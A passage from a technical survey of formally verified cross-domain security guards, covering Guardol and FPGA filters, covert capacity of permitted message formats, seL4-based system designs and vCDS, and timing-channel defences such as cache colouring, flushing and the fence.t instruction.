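In 2014, the proof of this method still had a gap. When proving properties, Guardol represented matching by a function that computes derivatives one character at a time. HOL4 had checked that this function accepts exactly the strings that the expression describes. The guard, however, ran the state machine, and nobody had yet used a proof checker to confirm that it always agrees with the function. Brzozowski had proved this on paper. Hardin and Slind (2015) report in *Achieving High Speed and High Assurance in a Hardware-Based Cross-Domain System* that they had since formalised the proof in HOL4 and were using it in Guardol's code generation.

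### The speed of a hardware guard

The state machine is simple enough to build as a circuit. In 2015 Hardin and Slind adapted Guardol to produce VHDL, a language for describing hardware, for a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can configure after manufacture. The circuit examines one byte in each clock cycle. It reads memory in blocks of eight bytes, and each read costs one extra cycle, so eight bytes take nine cycles. At the board's clock rate of 167 MHz, the speed is

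```
167,000,000 × 8/9 bytes per second × 8 bits per byte ≈ 1.19 Gbit/s
```

This agrees with the reported figure of about 1.2 Gbit/s. The extra cycle that records the decision at the end of each message makes almost no difference for messages of ordinary length. The 2015 figure came from calculation and simulation, before the engineers had finished turning the VHDL into a working circuit. When they later tested the guard on the chip, its core processed data faster than gigabit Ethernet can deliver it in UDP packets.

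Speed matters for security because operators may feel pressure to inspect only some of the traffic when a guard is slow. But the circuit's speed also makes it easier to leak data quickly if the permitted format has room for it.

### What a permitted format can carry

The customer's log filter has plenty of room. It accepts a message that ends in a timestamp and a named group of key-value pairs, in a notation based on JSON, a common format for structured data. The part of the expression that describes the pairs is

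```
("\w{1,25}":"\w{1,30}",?)+
```

Here `\w` means any of 63 characters: the 26 letters in upper and lower case, the ten digits and the underscore. A value can have up to 30 of them. Each character can carry log₂ 63 ≈ 5.98 bits, so a full value can carry about 179 bits. The same calculation for the rest of the message gives:

| Part of the message | What the filter permits | Hidden capacity |
|---|---|---|
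| Leading text | any characters except a new line | no limit |
| Timestamp | 13 digits, optionally followed by a colon and 3 more | about 53 bits |
| Name of the group | 1 to 20 characters | about 120 bits |
| Each key | 1 to 25 characters | about 149 bits |
| Each value | 1 to 30 characters | about 179 bits |
| Number of pairs | one or more | no limit |

Even a message with a single pair and no leading text has room for about 500 bits, nearly enough for two 256-bit encryption keys. If a message has leading text or extra pairs, the expression sets no limit, so only the maximum message size restricts how much it can carry.

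In the demonstration, this filter checked traffic going from the low network to the high network, mainly to keep out malformed input. The format's capacity would matter far more if someone used it for traffic going the other way. The proof would not prevent a leak, because it guarantees that the guard accepts exactly the strings the expression describes, which include a stolen key written in letters and digits.

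The expression also appears to contain a mistake. The `,?` makes the comma after each pair optional, so the filter accepts two pairs with no comma between them, as well as a comma after the last pair. JSON allows neither. A program on the high network that expects valid JSON could therefore receive invalid JSON, even though the filter's proof is sound.

Designers can reduce the channel's capacity by tightening the message format. A status field with four permitted values carries 2 bits, and if the guard writes the timestamp from its own clock, the sender can't directly choose the digits. Designers can also limit how many messages cross in a day, as a device protecting model weights would probably have to. A hostile program can still signal through information the receiver needs, such as a vehicle's speed.

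### Filters proved down to the machine code

The mistake with the comma shows why a guard's author needs evidence that an expression means what it should. Hardin, Slind and colleagues worked on this in a project for DARPA, the US defence research agency, under its Cyber-Assured Systems Engineering (CASE) programme. They published the results in 2020. In their example, a filter running on seL4 checks coordinates between a drone's radio and its flight planner. The designer states the permitted values as ordinary inequalities:

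```
−90 ≤ latitude ≤ 90
−180 ≤ longitude ≤ 180
0 ≤ altitude ≤ 15000
```

The tools turn the inequalities into a regular expression over the bytes of the message. HOL4 then proves automatically that a set of coordinates satisfies the inequalities if and only if its encoding matches the expression. The designer can check three lines of arithmetic instead of an unreadable regular expression.

The values in the example are whole numbers, so there are 181 × 361 × 15,001 permitted combinations, or about 980 million. Each set of coordinates can therefore carry just under 30 bits, compared with the 40 that the encoding's five bytes could hold if unrestricted. The theorem by itself covers only byte strings that encode some set of coordinates, so the designer must separately ensure that the expression accepts no other strings, such as longer ones.

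The tools next generate a filter program in CakeML, a dialect of ML with a verified compiler. The proofs show that the filter forwards exactly the messages that match the expression (safety). They also show that it never crashes or gets stuck, so it eventually processes each message, as long as messages keep arriving and seL4 keeps providing what the filter needs (liveness). The compiler's correctness theorem extends these results to the machine code. In 2014, Hardin and Slind had named CakeML as a way to avoid having to trust either the translation into Ada or the Ada compiler.

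Some steps are still trusted rather than proved. The filter sends and receives messages through C code that connects it to seL4, and its proof assumes that these calls behave as expected, much as a proof about GUARD must make assumptions about how `Recv` behaves. The team also ran the CakeML compiler as an ordinary program. Running it inside HOL4 would give stronger evidence, but a build would take hours instead of seconds.

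Slides by Hatcliff (2025) show message filters in a related drone demonstration, in which a tool called HAMR generates the system's code for seL4 from a design model.

### Nested formats and changeable policies

A regular expression cannot describe formats that nest to any depth, such as general JSON and XML. A state machine has a fixed number of states, so it cannot count an unlimited number of opening brackets and check that each one closes. Regular expressions are also not suited to messages in which one field determines whether another is valid.

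A parser can handle nesting by recording each open bracket on a stack. In 2026, Cliche, Brock and colleagues, in *Secure Cross-Domain Data Validation with Field Programmable Gate Arrays*, put such a parser between two virtual machines on an FPGA. Their tools generate the parser from a formal grammar for JSON. It checks about 24 Mbit/s, roughly a fiftieth of the speed of the 2015 circuit, although the hardware differs. Cliche and colleagues call the design "formally verifiable", which is a weaker claim than saying they have verified it. A sender can still put any text in the strings of a valid JSON message, so a guard would also need rules about the contents.

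EverParse, a tool that generates C parsers with machine-checked proofs, offers stronger evidence. Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers (2026), in *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*, used it to build a gate that controls which web requests may reach a device such as a firewall. They were responding to a series of faults in commercial security gateways. In one, the policy was fine, but attackers could bypass the login on Palo Alto Networks firewalls because two components interpreted the same web address differently.

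The gate first puts everything relevant to a decision into a 75-byte block. The block holds the user's role and permissions, a count of recent requests, eight access rules, and the request itself. The EverParse program then reads the block once from start to finish and accepts it only if the request count is below a limit and at least one rule matches. Suppose one rule lets administrators change the firewall's policy and another lets operators read it. If an operator tries to change the policy, the first rule doesn't match the operator's role and the second doesn't match the type of request, so the gate rejects the attempt.

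Unused rule slots contain a special value that no request can match. A gate with no active rules therefore rejects everything, and programmers do not have to remember to add a default refusal.

The Z3 solver proved that the generated code accepts a block exactly when the written definition of the policy does, for all possible rules, users and requests. An administrator can therefore edit the rules without a new proof, as with Turnstile's `acl-eval`. Adding a web address requires running the tools again, and adding a new kind of rule requires new proofs. EverParse generates about 4,000 lines of C from the 245-line specification. For comparison, Iammongkol and colleagues cite about 480,000 lines of proof for seL4's 10,000 lines of code.

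Much of this economy comes from the gate's limited function. The program cannot reread its input, so a rule cannot use a wildcard to cover a family of addresses. The language could still express the complete access list of OPNsense, an open-source firewall with 420 distinct addresses.

Iammongkol and colleagues prove that the gate enforces its policy, but not that the policy is secure. They also assume that the C compiler is correct, while the proofs about Turnstile and the CakeML filters need no such assumption about their compilers. The gate takes each user's role from an unverified login component. seL4 prevents a fault in that component from corrupting the gate, but the component could still give an operator an administrator's role.

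## Building a cross-domain system from a verified kernel and a guard

The buyer of a cross-domain system wants a guarantee about the whole machine, for example that no track in `outbox` ever contains a sensor name. Neither the kernel's proof nor the guard's is enough alone. seL4's theorems don't restrict what GUARD releases, and a proof about GUARD assumes that no other program can write to `outbox`. *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014), a paper by General Dynamics and the Australian research centre NICTA, lists what engineers still have to prove: that the system starts in the right configuration, that the trusted parts behave, and that nothing the untrusted parts do can cause harm.

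### From a drawing to a running configuration

Designers start by diagramming the permitted flows. No proof can show that the diagram matches what the owners of the two networks want. Administration is easy to leave out of the diagram, but someone has to update the guard's policy, read its log and install new software, and each of these tasks needs a path into or out of the trusted part.

The designer then turns the arrows in the drawing into capabilities. Andronick, Klein and Murray note in *Formal System Verification for Trustworthy Embedded Systems* (2012) that a larger seL4 system can easily contain hundreds of thousands of capabilities. Designers therefore use tools. CAmkES, a component framework for seL4, compiles a description of components and connections into capDL, a language for describing capability distributions. VM Composer, from the engineering company DornerWorks, generates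 a configuration from a diagram. A fault in such a tool could add a flow that is not in the drawing, so someone has to verify the tool or check its output.

The system must create exactly this configuration at start-up. seL4's proof of this step is complete only on 32-bit Arm, and even there it leaves out the kernel's own start-up code.

Next, the engineers have to prove that each trusted component behaves correctly. A component must be trusted if its capabilities would let it break the policy. In the drawing, only GUARD has such capabilities. But unless an IOMMU confines a network card's direct memory access, the card's driver must be trusted too.

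Drivers are hard to verify because their correctness depends on the device. In the seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit abstracts, Michal Podhradsky of the verification company Galois explains how a team verified an existing Ethernet driver for a deployed system. The team had to replace the seL4 calls with stand-ins that had minimal specifications and reconstruct a model of the device from Intel's datasheet. Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney warns in the same collection that datasheets are often incorrect or incomplete. His group derives device specifications from the circuit descriptions of an open-source chip, which is impossible for a device whose maker keeps the design secret.

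### Combining the proofs

Andronick, Klein and Murray built a framework in Isabelle/HOL for the last step. It handles invariants, which are conditions that hold at the start and that no step of the system can break. For the tracks, the invariant could be that no message in `outbox` contains a sensor name. It holds at the start because `outbox` is empty. The proof then considers each kind of step:

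| Step | Why `outbox` stays clean | Who proves it |
|---|---|---|
| HIGH's or LOW's program runs | The program cannot write to `outbox` | Kernel developers, once |
| The kernel acts for HIGH or LOW | The integrity theorem forbids the change | Kernel developers, once |
| GUARD's program runs | GUARD writes only filtered tracks | Guard developers |
| The kernel acts for GUARD | The call does not put anything forbidden in `outbox` | Guard developers, using the kernel's specification |

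The first two rows hold even if HIGH and LOW run millions of lines of hostile code. The designer only has to show that the invariant does not depend on anything those programs can change.

The researchers proved that such pieces combine into a theorem about the whole system's source code. They had not yet supplied the pieces for a real system, and they called the assumptions about trusted components more speculative than the rest. The framework also did not yet cover interrupts, devices or concurrent programs.

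A guard that is correct on its own can still fail when other components run concurrently. Suppose GUARD checks a track in `inbox` and finds it clean, but its turn ends before it copies the track to `outbox`. HIGH then writes a sensor name into the same memory, and GUARD copies it out on its next turn. A proof that treats the guard as a function from a message to a verdict would not rule this out. To prevent it, GUARD has to copy each track into private memory first and check the copy.

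Private memory also simplifies the guard's proof. Andronick and colleagues planned to handle interruptions by reordering steps. HIGH cannot access GUARD's private memory or registers, so anything HIGH does during a private computation could equally have happened before it, and the proof can treat the computation as uninterrupted. This reasoning does not apply to `inbox`, which HIGH can change.

Confidentiality is a property of pairs of runs, so the designer cannot prove with an invariant alone that no information about the sensor reaches LOW. The proof also requires the kernel's confidentiality theorem.

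### NICTA's secure access controller

NICTA's researchers had already tried this approach on a prototype secure access controller. The device connects a user's terminal to several classified networks, one at a time, so the user does not need a separate terminal for each. It must not let data pass from one network to another. The terminal has to exchange data in both directions with whichever network the user selects, so a fixed set of one-way flows would not work.

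The device needs network drivers, routing software and a web server, which the designers took from Linux and other existing software. *Formal System Verification for Trustworthy Embedded Systems*, an earlier report by Andronick and Klein with the same title, describes a design in which none of this software needs to be trusted. An untrusted router, running Linux, carries traffic between the terminal and one network. A second untrusted Linux component provides the web page where the user chooses a network. The only trusted component is the router manager, which has about 1,500 lines of code.

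When the user switches from network A to network B, the router manager deletes the router, clears its memory, and wipes the registers and buffers of the terminal's network card. It then creates a new router with access to the terminal and to B, so no router ever has access to both networks. The trusted software came to about 9,000 lines instead of millions, including the 7,500 lines that seL4 had at the time.

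For the proof, the researchers gave each component and network card a flag meaning "may contain data from A". Only A's card starts with the flag. A component becomes flagged when it reads from something flagged, a flagged component passes the flag to whatever it writes to, and a wipe removes the flag. The researchers expressed the information-flow requirement as an invariant and proved that B's card never acquires the flag.

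The model lets untrusted components take any action their capabilities permit, in any order. The router manager follows a fixed list of operations, with some choices left open. The proof took an inexperienced Isabelle user about six weeks. The researchers also modelled the device in SPIN, which automatically searches a system's possible states. This took less than a day, but SPIN could check the final design only under simplifying assumptions.

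The result covers the design, but the researchers had not proved that the router manager's C code follows the list or that the model's operations match seL4's. By 2012 they had a more detailed specification of the router manager, but still no proof of its code. The flags also don't account for timing, and the wipe works only if its programmer knows every place where the network card can store data.

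The theorem also assumes that the terminal does not store data from A and send it to B. The theorem does not protect the user from a hostile web page, which could connect the terminal to B while displaying "A". The user might then type A's secrets into B, and the theorem would still hold.

### Several networks on one screen

The Cross Domain Desktop Compositor displays windows from several networks at once. Australia's defence research organisation, DST Group, developed it with Trustworthy Systems. DST Group's fact sheet *Cross Domain Desktop Compositor* classes it as an access system, which lets users see and operate computers on different networks from one desk.

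According to Trustworthy Systems' *Cross Domain Desktop Compositor*, trusted hardware combines the video signals, each of which includes the positions of its windows. Software on seL4 controls this hardware and directs the user's keyboard and mouse input. The software therefore never has to combine pictures from different networks, but users must trust the video hardware. The project won two national Australian technology awards in 2017. Trustworthy Systems presents it as a showcase for a new way to build critical systems, so it is safer to count it as a prototype than a fielded product.

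The main danger is that the software might send a keystroke to the wrong network. A single buffer may hold Secret text at one moment and unclassified text the next, depending on which window the user has selected, and several threads share the data. Toby Murray, Robert Sison and Kai Engelhardt developed a logic called COVERN for programs like this. Each thread's proof includes assumptions about what the other threads will not do, such as change the selected network while this thread forwards a key, and the guarantees this thread gives them in return. COVERN combines these proofs into a proof of noninterference for the whole program.

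In 2018, researchers used COVERN to verify a model of the compositor's security-critical software. Unlike the NICTA framework, COVERN handles both concurrency and confidentiality. The proof is about the model, so it does not cover the video hardware or, by itself, the C code on the device.

Andrew Ruef of the US Institute for Defense Analyses presented a related "display diode" at the seL4 Summit (2026). It lets a user work in real time with a display from another security domain. seL4 separates the components, and only one small program, a broker, has access to both domains. The user's input presumably travels in the opposite direction to the picture, so the broker must control that path too. Ruef's abstract describes an implementation but no proof about the broker.

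### The US Air Force's vCDS

Daughety and colleagues designed vCDS (virtual cross-domain solution) to run on ordinary servers, including those in a remote data centre. Their prototype uses classified knowledge of attacks to inspect unclassified network traffic without revealing that knowledge.

Packets arrive in a low-side virtual machine running Linux, which attaches to each one a hash, a short value computed from the packet's contents. The packets pass through one-way shared memory to a high-side Linux machine, where Snort, an intrusion-prevention program, inspects them. Packets that Snort accepts go to a guard that runs directly on seL4. The guard recomputes the hash to check that the high side has not altered the packet, applies rules about addresses and ports, and returns the packet to the low side.

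This guard's task is simpler than the track guard's because it should release only data that came from the low side. But hostile software on the high side can still signal up to one bit per packet by choosing which packets to drop. The prototype's measured speed with processing was 151 million bytes a second. At that speed, with 1,500 bytes per packet, the high side could leak about 100,000 bits a second to an accomplice on the low side. If the hash uses no secret key, the high side could also alter a packet and compute a matching hash.

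Daughety and colleagues measured how much separation slowed vCDS by comparing it with an ordinary Linux process that used shared memory. Moving data from low to high was 19.1% slower on vCDS, at 327 million bytes a second instead of 404 million. When the high side also processed the data, vCDS was 29.7% slower.

The design uses AMD processors that encrypt each virtual machine's memory to protect it from people with physical access to the server. Using this encryption means that part of the trusted computing base is unverified. Daughety and colleagues write that without it the design has "complete formal verification" but is unsuitable for remote use.

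Even without the encryption, their claim is too strong. AMD's processors use x86, and seL4's verified x86 configuration excludes virtual machines and has no security theorems. The guard's hash function was also unverified, and the designers used several versions of it to try to make it more reliable. The one-way shared memory is weaker than a physical diode because both sides use the same processor, and timing may carry information backwards. According to Sison (2026), seL4 features to prevent such flows were still under development.

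Daughety and colleagues also acknowledged that they could not verify the CAmkES configuration. A year later, *Auditing a Software-Defined Cross Domain Solution Architecture*, by Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues, described a checking tool to address this. The designer labels each component as low or high. The tool reads the capDL file, draws a graph of which components can read or write what, and compares it with every connection that could ever arise. The method relies on a theorem that seL4 components cannot gain authority beyond what their initial connections allow.

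The published algorithm, however, takes its list of possible connections from those already in the configuration. The comparison would therefore succeed even if a designer had mistakenly let the low side read the high side's memory. Checking the labels could catch this mistake, but the algorithm does not check them. CAmkES also leaves certain connections out of the capDL file, so the tool cannot detect them. Daughety and colleagues had not verified the tool itself.

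### Was vCDS the first with a verified base?

*Cross-Domain Solution Architecture* (2024), a patent application for the vCDS design, states that, to its authors' knowledge, "no existing CDS uses a formally verified TCB" (trusted computing base). Turnstile is a counterexample. It was already accredited for use with classified networks, and proofs cover both the partitioning of its AAMP7G processor and its rule-checking machine code.

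A standard strict enough to exclude Turnstile would also exclude vCDS, with its unverified guard, memory encryption and support for virtual machines. So it would not help the applicants to object that the AAMP7G proof covers only a model of the microcode, or that some trusted parts of Turnstile have no proof. Two earlier prototypes, the secure access controller and the desktop compositor, also used seL4. vCDS may still have been the first cross-domain system for the cloud to combine a verified kernel with encrypted memory.

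Potts and colleagues recommended that every verification claim state exactly what was verified and under which assumptions. Following that advice would have prevented this dispute.

### An objection to separation kernels

In *A High-assurance, Virtual Guard Architecture*, Heckman, Schell and Reed argue that most guards on the US government's list of available products in 2012 depended on weak operating systems, but that separation kernels were the wrong remedy. They worked for Aesec, which offered a competing kernel called GEMSOS. A separation kernel has no reference monitor, so enforcement of the security policy is spread throughout the system, which they considered potentially difficult and risky to certify.

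GEMSOS gives every piece of data a secrecy level and a set of integrity categories. A process can change data only if it has all the data's categories. The proposed guard uses these to force each message through a fixed sequence:

| Process | Writes to | Secrecy | Integrity categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input handler | Input queue | High | 1 |
| Input manager | High buffer | High | 1, 2 |
| Downgrader | Low buffer | Low | 1, 2 |
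| Output manager | Output queue | Low | 1, 2, 3 |

Category 1 identifies this guard, so processes without that category cannot interfere with it. The input handler lacks category 2, so it cannot skip the input manager. The downgrader lacks category 3, so its output must pass through the output manager, where designers could add further checks. Only the downgrader may read High data and write Low data, and the kernel prevents it from operating outside that range. A second guard with its own identifying category could run on the same computer.

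The NSA had evaluated GEMSOS as part of a network processor at Class A1, the highest level of the American standard that preceded the Common Criteria. A1 required a formal specification and a mapping from it to the source code. This is weaker assurance than seL4's proof about the code. The evaluation covered only applications confined to one secrecy level, although the evaluators noted that GEMSOS correctly restricts programs that span several levels. BLACKER, an NSA system for secure communication over a military network, used the GEMSOS kernel, but the virtual guard was only an initial prototype.

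Potts and colleagues' paper answers part of Heckman and colleagues' objection, though it was not written as a reply. In the design it recommends, the kernel controls all access and the other trusted components are few enough to verify, so enforcement with seL4's capabilities is not really scattered. GEMSOS also needs a trusted guard. Its labels do not determine whether the downgrader removes a sensor name, so the downgrader needs the same kind of proof as GUARD.

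The objection is stronger for configuration. seL4 treats a mistaken arrow from HIGH to LOW like any other arrow. GEMSOS would stop a process from writing High data to a Low file unless an administrator had given that process special permission. The labels in the vCDS audit tool are an attempt to add a similar check.

Heckman and colleagues also worry about attackers who plant malicious code during development or delivery. A proof down to machine code would expose a back door that the compiler had inserted into the kernel, but it would not show that the delivered computer runs the verified kernel. GEMSOS checks its software cryptographically when it starts, and A1 required controls on development and distribution. A system built on seL4 needs similar protections.

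### Use by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's technical authority on cyber security, began studying seL4 in 2016. One of its staff gave a talk about the work since then at the 2026 seL4 Summit. According to the abstract, the NCSC first worked out how seL4's guarantees relate to its own methods for assessing security systems, then invested in the software and tools around the kernel. Over the past few years it has worked on several projects to build products and systems with seL4, including real-world deployments.

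The abstract does not name these products or mention approval for use between classified networks. It is good evidence that a national security authority considers seL4 useful in practice, but not that the NCSC has accredited a guard built on it. At the same summit, Kry10, whose operating system is based on seL4, presented a poster on an "OT Network Guard". OT, or operational technology, means the computers that control industrial equipment. A guard there might protect machinery from harmful commands instead of keeping military secrets.

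## Timing channels and hardware outside the proofs

seL4's confidentiality theorem ignores time, so a hostile program in HIGH can send secrets to LOW through the timing of operations, without writing to any memory that LOW can read. An operating system can block most of these timing channels if the processor provides the right instructions, but the proof that seL4 does so is unfinished.

### Signalling through a cache

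The innermost data cache of a typical Intel processor from the 2010s holds 32 KiB, divided into 64 sets of eight 64-byte lines. The address of a piece of data determines its set, and when a set is full, new data displaces old data. HIGH and LOW can use this to communicate even if they share no memory:

1. LOW fills the cache by reading a 32 KiB buffer of its own.
2. During its turn, HIGH picks a number from 0 to 64 and reads enough of its own data to fill that many sets.
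3. On its next turn, LOW reads its buffer again and measures the total time. The more of LOW's data HIGH has displaced, the longer this takes, so LOW can estimate the number.

Each round can carry up to log₂ 65 bits, or about 6. This method, called prime and probe, also works with other parts of the processor that speed up repeated work, such as the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which stores the locations of memory pages, and the branch predictors, which predict what a program will do next. Removing LOW's clock is rarely practical.

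A legitimate program can also be the sender. In the Spectre attacks, made public in 2018, an attacker causes the processor to briefly run instructions that the program would not otherwise have reached. The processor cancels the results but leaves traces in the cache. GUARD holds the full tracks, so it might leak them this way even if its proof is complete.

### Why the theorem stays true

A noninterference theorem compares two runs of a system. Suppose HIGH holds the sensor name R7 in the first run and fills seven cache sets, then holds R9 in the second and fills nine. LOW then reads its own buffer and gets the same bytes in both runs. The model includes neither the cache nor how long a read takes, so LOW's observations are identical and the theorem holds. On the real machine, LOW's read takes slightly longer in the second run, and LOW learns the sensor's name from the timing difference.

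Proofs about software rely on the specification of the processor's instruction set, which defines what each instruction computes but not how long it takes. *Granite* (2026) describes one remedy, a "leakage contract" that lists the events that may affect timing, such as the addresses a program reads. The programmer must then keep secrets out of those events. This could help someone writing GUARD or an encryption program, but not against HIGH, where a hostile program deliberately puts secrets into its addresses.

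### Colour, flush and wait

The operating system has to provide the defence against hostile programs. Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) built such a defence into an experimental version of seL4, described in *Time Protection*. Their principle is that any hardware state that affects speed must either belong to one domain alone or be reset to a fixed condition before another domain runs.

Large outer caches can be divided by colouring. In these caches, a page of physical memory can occupy only certain sets, and pages that compete for the same sets have the same "colour". The number of colours is

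```
cache size / (lines per set × page size)
```

Ge and colleagues tested an Arm board whose second-level cache holds 1 MiB, with 16 lines per set. With 4 KiB pages, that gives 16 colours. If HIGH's memory uses eight of them and LOW's uses the other eight, neither can displace the other's data from that cache. The 32 KiB Intel cache has only one colour, so this method cannot divide it.

The kernel's own code also needs colouring. In one experiment, the two domains had separate colours but shared a kernel. HIGH signalled through its choice of system call, and LOW detected which parts of the kernel had entered the cache. The channel carried 395 bits per second. Giving each domain its own copy of the kernel reduced the leak from 0.79 bits per signal to 0.0006.

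The kernel must flush any hardware state it cannot partition, so it resets the inner caches, the TLB and the branch predictors whenever it switches domains. The flush opens another timing channel, because the processor must write modified lines back to memory before it can empty the data cache. HIGH can therefore delay LOW's next turn by modifying more lines. On the Arm board, this channel carried 1.4 bits per switch.

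The kernel therefore starts LOW only at a fixed time after the timer interrupt that ended HIGH's turn. This interval must be longer than the slowest possible flush. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) adds that it must cover any system call or interrupt that delays the switch. That delay is the "jitter" that users of INTEGRITY-178B had to allow for.

HIGH could also program a device to raise an interrupt during LOW's turn. In a test with 10-millisecond turns, the interrupt arrived about half a millisecond into the turn, and LOW could easily detect it. The kernel prevents this by blocking every interrupt that does not belong to the running domain, except the timer interrupt that ends the turn.

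These measures slow the system only slightly. On an Intel Haswell processor, a switch including the wait took 58.8 microseconds, or about 0.6% of a 10-millisecond turn. Most of the test programs ran less than 2% slower with half the cache, and the largest slowdown with all the protections on was 5.5%.

### What the measurements showed

Ge and colleagues measured a channel by having one program send many known signals while another recorded its own timings. They estimated the mutual information, the average number of bits the receiver learns from each signal. Noise produces a small positive estimate even when there is no channel, so they shuffled the timings at random to find how large an estimate noise alone could produce, and counted only larger estimates as leaks.

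The table gives the results in thousandths of a bit per signal, with the noise limit in brackets.

| Channel | Haswell, unprotected | Haswell, protected | Arm Cortex-A9, unprotected | Arm Cortex-A9, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| Inner instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| TLB | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
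| Branch target buffer | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
| Branch history buffer | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | 1,900 | 1.4 (1.4) |

Only one substantial leak remained, of 50.5 thousandths of a bit per signal through Haswell's second-level cache. Ge and colleagues attributed it to the prefetcher, a circuit that loads data before a program requests it. Disabling the data prefetcher reduced the leak to 6.4 thousandths, still slightly above the noise limit. If two domains took alternate 10-millisecond turns, there would be 50 signals per second. With the prefetcher on, the leak would then carry about 2.5 bits per second, enough to send a 256-bit encryption key in under two minutes.

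The Arm figure for the branch target buffer appears to rise from 7.5 to 62.2 under protection, but 62.2 is below the noise limit of 73.5. The test found no evidence of a leak there, though it was too noisy to detect a small one.

A companion study asked whether an operating system could close every on-core channel if it ignored the cost. Ge, Yarom and Heiser (2018), in *No Security Without Time Protection*, tested three Intel processors and one Arm processor, released between 2011 and 2015. They used every reset the chips offered and disabled the data prefetcher. Each processor still leaked:

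| Channel still open after every reset | Sandy Bridge (Intel) | Haswell (Intel) | Skylake (Intel) | HiKey (Arm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner instruction cache | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Branch target buffer | no | yes | yes | no |
| Branch history buffer | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Intel's response to Spectre included new controls for the branch predictors. The first version closed only some of the timing channels through the predictors, and Intel withdrew it because it caused some computers to have trouble starting. A later version closed all the remaining ones on the newer Intel chips. The kernel still had to empty every level of cache, because Intel had no instruction for flushing the inner caches alone. On Sandy Bridge this could take 12 milliseconds, longer than a 10-millisecond time slice.

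These chips are old, but Sison said in 2026 that modern processors still largely lacked at least some of the features time protection needs.

### A processor instruction for resetting the core

RISC-V is an open instruction set, so researchers can add the missing features. *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) introduced the instruction `fence.t` ("temporal fence"), which resets the processor core so that the speed of later instructions does not depend on what ran before. In *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022) compared three versions of the instruction on CVA6, an open-source processor. Their instruction also makes the switch between domains take the same time whatever ran before.

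On CVA6, `fence.t` closed every known timing channel. It added 0.4% to the circuit's size and took no longer than flushing the data cache. But CVA6 executes instructions in order, while faster processors reorder them and hold far more hidden state. *fence.t.s* (Wistoff, Heiser and Benini, 2024) extended the method to one of these, the OpenC910. With some of the work moved into software, the extended method gave full protection and reduced performance by 1.0%.

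Cheshire, a RISC-V platform built around CVA6, also improves on cache colouring. Colouring divides a cache into equal parts at fixed positions, and the kernel cannot reliably flush one part alone. Cheshire's outermost cache lets the kernel choose the size of each partition and flush it separately. As of September 2026, the developers were still adding the wait required after each flush.

seL4's proof will assume that `fence.t` works. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection*, the Munich company PlanV will formally verify the circuit that implements it.

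### Proving time protection

A proof about timing cannot track each memory access because chip makers do not publish the exact order in which a processor reads memory or the rule by which a cache discards data. seL4's earlier confidentiality proof removed all nondeterminism from the kernel's specification, but here the nondeterminism is in the hardware.

*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) replaces the exact sequence of accesses with a set of "touched addresses", which contains every address that might be accessed during a domain's turn, including some that never are. The proof covers every possible sequence of accesses within the set, so it holds for whichever one the hardware performs.

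The model extends seL4's existing one with a clock, cache partitions, and on-core state that the kernel can flush. A switch from HIGH to LOW changes them.

| Moment | On-core state | HIGH's cache partition | LOW's cache partition | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIGH's turn ends | may depend on secrets | may depend on secrets | independent of secrets | may depend on secrets |
| After the flush | fixed | may depend on secrets | independent of secrets | may depend on secrets |
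| After the wait | fixed | may depend on secrets | independent of secrets | fixed |

When LOW starts, it can observe everything in the last row except HIGH's partition. Nothing it can observe depends on HIGH's secrets, so the proof need not consider how LOW might take its measurements.

Under the resulting theorem, which has been checked in Isabelle/HOL, a kernel has time protection if it touches only addresses in the running domain's partition, performs the switch correctly, and satisfies a slightly stronger version of seL4's confidentiality property. The hardware must also behave as the model describes. For example, the time a flush takes must have a known maximum and depend only on state held on the core.

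The theorem covers a single core running one program at a time, without hyperthreading. With several cores, HIGH could slow LOW down by using the memory bus heavily, and Ge and colleagues thought existing hardware probably could not prevent this.

Writing the proof exposed a mistake in the earlier defence by Ge and colleagues. The copies of the kernel still shared a little data, and the kernel read all of it at each switch to put the cache into a known state. Buckley and colleagues realised that ordinary reads cannot guarantee this state without knowledge of the cache's rule for discarding data. They concluded that nearly all the shared data could be made private, and that the kernel could access the rest in the same order every time.

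The remaining task is to prove that seL4 meets the theorem's conditions. The original plan was for the kernel's specification to record each address touched as it ran. But this made reading memory change the model's state, and many existing proofs depend on reads changing nothing. In *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) counted about 685 breakages in those proofs, besides those the team had already repaired.

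The researchers now fix the set of addresses in advance and prove that the kernel's references to objects never point outside that set. In September 2026, they were still working on this proof for the abstract specification. For the C code, *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (Liang, 2025) demonstrated a method on a small part of the kernel.

Nobody had proved that seL4 prevents timing channels. The planned theorem covers only domains that never communicate, so it would not apply to the track system, where HIGH sends to GUARD and GUARD sends to LOW.

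### The return path of a one-way link

Communication also creates timing channels. Suppose LOW sends reports up to HIGH through a buffer and has to wait whenever the buffer is full. HIGH can signal a 1 by emptying the buffer and a 0 by leaving it full. If HIGH acknowledges each report, it can also signal by varying the delay before each acknowledgement.

In the track system, the return path runs from LOW to HIGH. If LOW stops reading tracks, `outbox` fills up, and if GUARD then stops accepting new tracks, HIGH can detect the change. An attacker on the coalition network could use this signal to tell a hostile program in HIGH which secret to hide in the next tracks, although the signal does not leak secrets by itself. GUARD can avoid this by discarding tracks when `outbox` is full, but those tracks never reach LOW.

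On a shared processor, HIGH can send information to LOW through cache timing even when acknowledgements are removed. Suppose LOW can write to a block of memory that HIGH can only read. HIGH's reads still change what is in the cache, and LOW can detect the change by timing its next access. Information could flow backwards in vCDS this way.

Sethu (2025), in *A Usable System Model for Time Protection*, looked for a way to transfer data on seL4 without this backward flow. Sison summarises three options that Sethu evaluated:

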